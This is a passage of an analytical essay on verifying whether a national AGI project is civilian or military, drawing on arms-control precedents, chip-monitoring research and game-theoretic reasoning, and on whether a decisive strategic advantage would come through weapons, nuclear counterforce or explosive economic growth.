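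Vaynman and Volpe checked their theory against 24 technologies, and most fit it. The evidence is thinner for the technologies where they expect agreements to fail, because there are only five. One is biotechnology, where states signed a treaty, though without inspections. Another is motor vehicles, which they count as strong support for the theory although they list no attempt to negotiate limits. The theory is therefore better at explaining why some agreements are hard to reach than at proving that any are impossible.

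They place AI in this last group. Inspectors probably won't be able to tell military AI from civilian AI unless they can examine the inside of a system. States will refuse that access because the same methods are used in so many other products and weapons.

### Uranium enrichment

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power stations need 3 to 5 per cent, and weapons designers usually want about 90. An inspector can measure the percentage in a sample taken at an enrichment plant.

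Dasdan calls nuclear technology separable for this reason, whereas Vaynman and Volpe rate it as hard to distinguish. The ratings differ because one describes a plant as seen from inside and the other as seen from outside. From outside, a plant that makes reactor fuel looks like a plant that makes bomb material, because both use the same centrifuges. Enriching natural uranium to 4 per cent also takes roughly three-quarters of the work needed to reach 90 per cent. But inspectors inside the plant can learn a great deal by measuring enrichment, and they learn little about the rest of the country's armed forces.

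AI has no equivalent of the uranium enrichment level, which helps distinguish civilian nuclear programs from military ones. A rival can't tell what a model is for from the amount of computing involved, and no level of ability is useful only to civilians.

Dasdan concludes that civilian and military AI are "completely inseparable". But some military AI is built into missiles or drones, which an inspector can see and count.

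### Chips, training runs, weights and weapons

Hickey (2024), in *The GPT Dilemma*, takes general-purpose models apart and rates how easily a rival could distinguish civilian from military versions of each part. The table applies those ratings to four things an inspector might want to examine, and adds how widely each is used:

| Part | How easy to distinguish | Who uses it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chips | Low to medium | Civilian and military data centres |
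| Training runs | Low, because the data are mostly general | Civilian and military developers |
| Weights | Very low | Anyone with a copy and enough computers |
| Weapons platforms | High | Mostly armed forces |

Civilian and military training runs are hard to tell apart, but the data used to specialise a finished model can help. This dataset is much smaller than the original training data and reveals more about what the developer wants. For example, a civilian project would struggle to explain why it used thousands of satellite images with the missile launchers labelled.

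Hickey thinks limits on weapons platforms are more practical than limits on AI models. One precedent is the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Inspectors counted missiles, checked serial numbers and watched the destruction without needing to know what software the missiles ran.

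A rival can also learn a system's purpose from its hardware when the software wouldn't show it. Hickey's example is Aegis, an American missile defense system that works against short- and medium-range missiles but not the longer-range ones in Russia's arsenal. The United States could therefore deploy it against Iran without seeming to threaten Russia as much. A general model that learned to predict the path of a medium-range missile might also predict the path of a long-range one, but the Aegis interceptor still couldn't reach that missile.

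Dasdan therefore seems right about chips, training runs and weights, but not about finished weapons. Hickey concedes, though, that inspectors would find it difficult to confirm which model a weapon runs, since its owner can easily change the software. They could count drones but couldn't easily tell which ones choose their own targets. Platform limits also wouldn't cover systems like Maven, which do their intelligence and targeting work on servers.

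### What monitoring chips can reveal

Most proposals for verifying AI agreements start with chips, which are expensive physical objects that only a few companies can make. Monitoring best reveals how much computing power a country has. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) judge that satellites reliably find data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 leading AI chips. Smaller sites are much easier to hide. The paper also cites an Epoch AI estimate that traces 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them.

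Monitoring can also reveal what kind of computing a chip is doing. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power supply of an Nvidia chip. They could tell from the current alone, with 97 per cent accuracy, whether the chip was training a model, running one or doing something unrelated to AI. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded the work an operator was allowed to do and then looked for anything different. This method flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second windows that contained undeclared training, even when Kimpson tried to disguise the training. Both experiments used a single chip, so a data centre with 100,000 of them would be a much harder test.

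Neither experiment tested whether a doctor's question can be distinguished from a targeting officer's, and there is little reason to expect the electrical current to differ between them. To learn what a model is being used for, inspectors need to know what goes into it and what comes out.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how a country might check what a rival's data centres are used for. The owner of a data centre declares what it trained and ran. Inspectors then check that the declaration is true, that the declared work follows the rules, and that no other work took place there or in a hidden data centre. They could use security features in the chips, devices that tap the data passing between chips, and power sensors. Whistleblowers, interviews with staff and ordinary spying would provide separate evidence.

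To limit military models, Baker and colleagues suggest restricting the training data, for example by forbidding data about weapons. But they warn that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military uses, while their scheme covers only work that occupies thousands of chips for months.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) discusses a more intrusive method, in which classifiers scan every prompt and answer for forbidden research. Inspectors could look for military work in the same way, but they would have the same trouble as a supplier's classifiers with requests that don't reveal their purpose.

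The method also works only on monitored chips, and running a finished model takes relatively few chips. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fits on a one-terabyte portable drive. The army could therefore run a copy in another building while the civilian project passed every inspection.

Technology may help more with the secrecy problem. Baker and colleagues propose running the inspectors' tests inside protected computers that release only a result such as "pass" or "fail". Inspectors could then confirm that a model complied without learning how it worked, which would remove much of the reason Vaynman and Volpe give for expecting AI agreements to fail. But many of the parts don't exist yet or haven't been tested against a determined attacker, and the TEE.fail attack has got past some existing protections of this kind. *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests that states that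 don't trust the monitoring could switch off their chips and let a rival's inspectors confirm it. Switching them off would also end their civilian benefits.

### The rival's best response

Suppose country A runs a sincerely civilian AGI project, and country B can't tell whether it is civilian. B can hold back or start a military program of its own. Some invented numbers for B's losses show the problem:

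| | A's project is civilian | A's project is military |
| --- | --- | --- |
| B holds back | 0 | 10 |
| B arms | 2 | 4 |

Let *p* be the probability B gives to A's project being military. Holding back costs B an average of 10*p*, and arming costs 2 + 2*p*, so B does better by arming once *p* is above 25 per cent. In general, B should arm when

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

where *C* is the cost of arming needlessly (2 here) and *L* is the loss that arming prevents if A's project is military (6 here).

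The formula includes B's belief about A but not A's actual intentions, so A's sincerity doesn't help unless B can see it. Once B arms, A faces an actual military program. If A's losses are the same as B's, A should arm too, and each loses 4 when both could have lost nothing. Scholars of international relations call this the security dilemma.

AGI probably makes the problem worse by raising *L*. If B thinks falling behind would be ruinous and puts *L* at 38, the threshold for arming falls to 5 per cent, so B should arm even if it sees only a 6 per cent chance that A's project is military.

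Inspections help only if a disguised military program is more likely to fail them than a civilian one. Suppose a civilian project always passes, and B starts out 40 per cent sure that A's project is military. If the inspection measured only the amount of computing, both kinds of project would pass, and B would stay at 40 per cent. An inspection would have to catch more than half of disguised programs for a pass to bring B's estimate below the 25 per cent threshold, and about 92 per cent of them for a pass to bring it below 5 per cent.

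B also has to consider what A might do later. A country that enriches uranium for power stations needs time to turn its stock into a bomb, and inspectors may notice during that time. A could copy its model's weights to a military network in hours. A's army would then have to connect the model to its data and software, which might give B some warning. But if the army already had a system like Maven, built to accept new models, B would have much less time to notice.

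American officials already reason somewhat like B when they cite China's military-civil fusion policy to justify restrictions. Chinese officials could make a similar case against an American civilian project by pointing to the commercial models on the Pentagon's classified networks.

### Signals that a military program couldn't afford

A promise is as easy to make for a military program as for a civilian one, so a rival learns almost nothing from it. The rival learns more from a step that would be acceptable for a civilian program but too damaging to a military one.

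West Germany faced this choice in 1967, during negotiations over the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. According to Vaynman and Volpe, its officials worried that the Soviets would use international inspectors to steal industrial secrets, but also recognised that inspections would let Moscow confirm that West Germany wasn't building a bomb, giving the Soviets less reason to attack. Inspections would have been riskier for a country with a secret bomb program, which could have lost the whole program rather than some commercial secrets.

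Inspectors at an AGI project could have a similar effect if they could see the training data, the user list and the connections to other networks. The commercial risk would be much larger than the one West Germany faced, because the weights themselves would be worth stealing.

Foreign staff could act as informal inspectors. If a project gave researchers from a rival country real responsibility for training its models, it would be hard to hide weapons work from them, but any spies among them would have access to the project's most valuable secrets. If it kept them in a harmless department, their presence would prove very little, since Biopreparat did real civilian research alongside its weapons work.

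How much B can learn about A's program from what A shares depends on what that is. A military program could give away a new cancer drug and lose almost nothing. Publishing the model's weights would give up A's lead but also arm B. A could instead let B's scientists use its best model on A's own servers, and Baker and colleagues think inspectors could eventually verify a rule of this kind. A military would probably hate to let a rival study the model its own systems depended on, while a civilian project would mostly be gaining customers.

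None of these signals rules out a secret copy of the weights. To reduce that risk, A could keep the weights in a data centre that both countries guard. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a digital fingerprint of all the data that enters or leaves a data centre, so inspectors can later check it against the declared work. This might also make it harder to send the weights out over the network unnoticed, and guards could search for portable drives. The arrangement would barely affect a civilian project's daily work but would take away a military program's main advantage, the ability to convert quickly. It would also give a rival some power over what might be the country's most valuable computers, so most governments would probably refuse.

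Vaynman and Volpe suggest that for technologies like AI, states may do better with rules about behaviour than with limits on what each side may have. B would watch for forbidden acts, such as an AI-run attack on its power grid, and wouldn't need to inspect A's data centre. They acknowledge that B could then respond only after the damage is done. Such rules would reassure B if it expected to survive the first violation and retaliate, but much less if it thought AGI could disable its defences in one attack, or if it feared A's economic dominance as much as A's weapons.

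## Whether decisive advantage comes through weapons or through the economy

Barring AGI from weapons use could prevent most of its strategic effect if AGI gives a country power mainly through new weapons, but would leave most of that effect in place if the power comes mainly from faster growth and science. A rival that fears falling far behind economically would not be much reassured by proof that an AGI project makes no weapons.

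In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the extreme case a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to let whoever has it "achieve complete world domination". Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) starts from this definition, which doesn't specify how a country gets the lead or whether it would use that lead.

The closest historical case is probably the United States between 1945 and 1949. It was the only country with nuclear weapons and made about half of the world's manufactured goods, but it didn't keep the Soviet Union out of Eastern Europe or stop it from building a bomb. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, told the careers charity 80,000 Hours on its podcast that American leaders didn't think the public would tolerate launching a surprise nuclear attack. He also thinks Bostrom's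 phrase "decisive strategic advantage" combines several different things, since the United States had far better technology than its opponents in Vietnam and Afghanistan and lost both wars.

### Weapons that AGI might provide

*Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025), Senate testimony based on a RAND paper written with Joel Predd, describes two ways AGI could change military power. One is a sudden "wonder weapon", such as a cyber tool that could disable a rival's ability to retaliate in cyberspace. This would favour whoever got AGI first. The other is a broader shift in how armed forces compete, such as a change in the balance between hiding and finding, or between a few precise weapons and many cheap ones. This would favour whoever adopted AGI best, as happened with the aircraft carrier.

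In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) say a state would have "subnuclear dominance" if its weapons could win most conflicts but would leave a rival's nuclear forces intact, so a nuclear power could still retaliate. If its weapons could also disable those forces, the state would have a "strategic monopoly".

| Possible weapon | What AGI might contribute | Effect on a rival's nuclear forces |
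| --- | --- | --- |
| Cyber attack on power, water and communications | Finding many flaws and exploiting them at once | They can still retaliate, unless the attack reaches their command network |
| Very large numbers of autonomous drones | Better designs, cheaper production, no pilots | They can still retaliate |
| Tracking of submarines and mobile launchers | Combining faint signals from many sensors | An attacker might destroy them all |
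| National missile defense | Cheaper interceptors, better at telling warheads from decoys | Missiles that survive an attack might not get through |

AGI could also speed up the science behind all of these. In the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster. The field would then make a century of progress by 2040, before the US Navy deployed the last of its twelve planned Columbia-class missile submarines.

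The tenfold figure is an assumption, and sensor research needs sea trials that better reasoning can't speed up that much. New designs also take time to become weapons. In the Perry World House collection, the political scientist James Fearon points out that even a brilliant idea for a drone swarm has to go through factories, production lines and thousands of small decisions before an army can use it.

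### Whether nuclear deterrence would survive

A nuclear power deters attack if enough of its weapons would survive a first strike to destroy the attacker's cities. Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by running a higher risk of nuclear war, so the side that cares more can beat a stronger opponent. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, but its weapons make it quite secure against invasion.

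Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, asked in Foreign Affairs in 2025 whether AI would end this, and concluded that it probably wouldn't. They explained to 80,000 Hours that an attacker would have to destroy the rival's weapons, cut off the orders to launch them or shoot down the missiles, and that each is very hard:

- Submarines hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, where radar barely works. They are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. One submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing even one could be disastrous.
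- Mobile launchers are easier to find, because AI is good at searching satellite images. But the defender can hang netting over roads, build decoys or drive faster, and none of this takes advanced technology.
- Command networks have many backups. Some bunkers are 700 metres underground, and British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister with instructions in case an attack destroys the country.
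- Missile defense has less than 30 minutes to track and hit warheads, and decoys cost much less than interceptors.

The attacker also has to succeed nearly everywhere at the same time. Suppose it must destroy 100 submarines and launchers and has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one. If the chances are independent, at least one target survives 63 per cent of the time. To be 99 per cent sure of destroying them all, the attacker would need about a 99.99 per cent chance with each. It could also never rehearse the whole attack. AI can help the defender too. Lonergan cites the RAND researcher Edward Geist, who expects AI to improve deception so much that it may act as a "fog of war machine".

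Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, replies that a disarming attack has been too expensive rather than impossible. Pimpale argues that by the mid-2030s, AI could make military hardware ten times cheaper for the country with the best models. That country could launch large numbers of radar and laser satellites to look for submarines, follow the submarines with underwater drones, and put tens of thousands of interceptors in space. More accurate missiles could carry smaller warheads and kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions, which might make leaders less reluctant to use them.

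A tenfold saving looks ambitious given Pimpale's own figures. At two American rocket companies, research and overheads account for about 50 to 70 per cent of spending. If AI did all of that work for nothing, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. The rest of the saving would have to come from building and launching the rockets, which involves physical labour and materials. Pimpale expects savings there too, because much of the price of specialised parts pays for design and testing. But in the article's example of missile defense, an interceptor costs $10 million and a missile costs $1 million, so a tenfold saving on interceptors would only make the two equally expensive. The side firing the missiles could then add cheap decoys. Fewer interceptors would be needed if a first strike had already destroyed most of the missiles.

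Some strategists also deny that an attack has to be perfect. The US government has long sought the ability to limit the damage from a nuclear war, reasoning that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. But most academics who study deterrence think the prospect of losing even a few cities would deter any sane leader.

The speed of AI progress is the bigger worry. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that nuclear weapons protect a state without comparable AI only temporarily, because it eventually won't be able to keep its forces safe. Winter-Levy accepts that AI could improve faster than a rival adapts, leaving the rival exposed for a while. A rival would notice a new network of ocean sensors, but it might not notice that an enemy had become much better at analysing intelligence it already had. Deterrence therefore looks fairly safe against a lead that takes years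 of visible construction, and much less safe against a large hidden one.

### Outgrowing everyone else

Tom Davidson, who wrote the Forethought piece, asks whether a country could get a decisive advantage without attacking anybody. Today, economies that grow at the same rate keep the same relative size. AGI could change this by letting a country turn output into more labour, in the form of chips and robots, which then produce more output. Growth would speed up as the economy got larger. Davidson models it like this:

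*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*)

*Y*₀ is the economy's starting output, *t* is time and *k* is a constant. The growth rate is *k* times current output, so an economy twice as large has twice the growth rate, and a small lead keeps widening.

Trade makes it harder for one country to outgrow the rest of the world. The United States produces about 25 per cent of world output, and if the other 75 per cent traded freely with one another, they would outgrow it. A country or alliance therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else. Davidson thinks the leader in AI could reach that share. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 per cent. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

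A simpler calculation gives a sense of how long it might take to get from a quarter to a half. Suppose the leader grows 30 per cent a year, the usual benchmark for "explosive" growth according to Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, and everyone else grows 3 per cent. The leader's output starts at a third of everyone else's, and the ratio rises by about 26 per cent a year. It has to triple for the leader to reach half of world output, which takes

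ln 3 / ln(1.30/1.03) ≈ 4.7 years.

To reach nine-tenths, the leader has to go from a third of everyone else's output to nine times as much, a factor of 27. That takes exactly three times as long, or about 14 years, because 27 is 3 cubed. The result depends heavily on both growth rates:

| Leader's growth | Everyone else's growth | Years to half of world output | Years to nine-tenths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
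| 100% | 3% | 1.7 | 5 |
| 30% | 3% | 4.7 | 14 |
| 20% | 3% | 7.2 | 22 |
| 10% | 3% | 17 | 50 |
| 6.8% | 3% | 30 | 91 |
| 30% | 20% | 14 | 41 |

The fifth row uses a RAND model in which AI agents could add 3.8 percentage points to growth. At that rate the leader would need a generation to reach half of world output, giving rivals plenty of time to respond. Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) weighs nine objections, including regulation and shortages of physical inputs, and concludes that explosive growth is plausible but that nobody should be very confident of it.

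The last row shows how much copying matters. If everyone else also starts growing at 30 per cent after three years, the leader's share stops rising at 40 per cent. If they take five years, it stops at 52 per cent. Under Davidson's equation even that small majority would keep growing, so a further delay of a couple of years could decide the outcome.

### How fast the technology would spread

Davidson takes the objection about copying most seriously. AGI would supply thinking, but most of the world's factories, machines and workers are outside the United States. American AI companies could make a lot of money by helping German manufacturers, for example, and German factories would then produce the new robots. To prevent this, Washington would have to ban profitable sales, even to friendly democracies. Davidson thinks this is most likely if the United States and its allies extend their export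 controls on chips to outgrow authoritarian countries.

Sytsma built a model of two competing economies to find out when an early lead lasts. In the model, better AI leads to wider use, which produces data and income, and the income pays for more chips. Copying and delays in investment narrow the gap. The lead kept growing in about four-fifths of the simulations. In 39 to 62 per cent of them, depending on the length of the head start and how quickly investment responded, the leader's income became at least 100 times the follower's within 20 years.

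These percentages aren't forecasts, because Sytsma assumed that AI can replace human labour completely and chose the other assumptions at random from wide ranges. For one of the most important assumptions, more than 60 per cent of the range makes a technological lead self-reinforcing, a condition present in 96 per cent of the runs that reached the hundredfold gap. The model is more useful for comparing responses. When a lead came from investment and wide use, measures such as restricting the leader's access to chips prevented the hundredfold gap in 68 per cent of cases, even after the leader had pulled five times ahead. When better AI was speeding up its own improvement, the same measures worked in only 6 per cent.

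In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that a country gains lasting power more by spreading a general-purpose technology through its whole economy than by inventing it. Germany led the chemical industry in the late 19th century, but the United States became the leading economic power by spreading machine tools and interchangeable parts through many industries, partly because its schools trained large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers. In the 1980s Japan led several electronics industries, but the United States used computers more widely. On this view, a country that kept AGI inside a few laboratories could lose ground to one that used a slightly worse system throughout its economy.

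In "Engines of Power", Ding and Allan Dafoe apply a similar argument to armed forces, with electricity as their main case. They argue that a general technology affects war broadly but slowly. It does so partly by making industry more productive, so it favours armies that can draw on a strong industrial base. Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, but some of electricity's largest military effects came roughly 60 years later, when it powered the smelters that made aluminium for aircraft in the Second World War.

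AGI might spread faster than this, because it could do much of the work of the engineers a country must train under Ding's theory. People could still slow its spread. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that a military unable to absorb AI is like a guest at a feast whose jaw is wired shut.

### How growth and weapons support each other

Growth alone might not let a country dominate a nuclear power. Winter-Levy points out that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States can't force Russia to give way on the issues Russia cares about most. A country with nine-tenths of world output would outproduce everyone else combined by 9 to 1, a smaller lead than America's over Russia. Such a country would have much more power over the many countries without nuclear weapons, which might depend on it for machines, medicines and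 computing.

But a country that rich could buy many weapons. After 14 years of 30 per cent growth, its economy would be about 40 times its original size. If it kept spending 3 per cent of its output on defense, its military budget would be larger than its entire original economy. Winter-Levy mentions a possible American missile defense system that would cost about $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. The richer country could afford many such systems, along with Pimpale's satellites and underwater drones, even if AI hadn't made them any cheaper. Fearon doubts this would be enough, because a desperate rival could smuggle nuclear devices into the country or hide them on the seabed. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear torpedo that missile defenses couldn't stop.

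Civilian science can also strengthen an army directly. Before the First World War, Germany developed the Haber-Bosch process, which makes ammonia for fertiliser. The process also reduced the country's dependence on imported saltpetre for explosives.

Weapons can also protect an economic lead, and the leader would probably need them. If its economy grew by 30 per cent a year, its share of world output would rise from 25 to about 30 per cent in the first year, and rivals would notice. Hendrycks and colleagues expect them to respond with sabotage, from cyber attacks that spoil a model's training to missile strikes on data centres. They call the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", and note that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s.

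Rivals might sabotage a civilian project too, because the economic growth it produces could later pay for an overwhelming military. Pruet and colleagues think the weaker side would have more reason to attack if AI's benefits came abruptly rather than gradually. Steady growth gives a rival no obvious moment to act, although waiting gets more dangerous each year.

The leader might also need force to make its lead permanent. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, and Davidson suggests that a country with a temporary lead could claim most of the solar system's resources before others get there. Other countries would have good reason to contest that claim.

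### What each route means for a civilian-only program

A ban on weapons use could do a great deal if AGI's power came mainly through weapons. A disarming attack would require satellites, underwater drones and interceptors, which someone would have to order. But much of the underlying research would look civilian. Pruet and colleagues note that AI is beginning to help the search for superconductors that work at higher temperatures. These could have many civilian benefits, but could also make it easier to detect the magnetic disturbance from a submarine's hull. A civilian program would have good reason to look for such materials, so a useful ban would have to apply to building a network for hunting submarines.

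If decisive advantage came mainly through economic growth, a weapons ban would do little to prevent it, because a project could serve only civilian customers and still leave other countries far behind. The rules on who can buy and use the AGI would then matter more than the rules on weapons. If the project sold its services to German and Indian manufacturers as readily as to American ones, much of the growth would happen abroad. If it served only domestic companies, rivals would have good reason to fear it even after inspectors had confirmed that it did no military work.

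Ding's theory gives a government some reason to prefer a civilian program. If lasting power comes from wide use of AGI across the economy, a country can compete without putting its defense department in charge, and secrecy rules might even slow it down. A civilian charter would still delay military gains more than prevent them, because the military could eventually draw on a stronger industrial base.

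That delay could give countries time to negotiate. Pimpale doubts that the leader would accept limits on its satellites or interceptors, because only the weaker side would gain from them. But the leader would also want its data centres safe from sabotage, and a civilian program could offer rivals access to the AGI in return for leaving the data centres alone. Both sides would have a reason to keep the deal, at least until the leader became strong enough not to fear sabotage.
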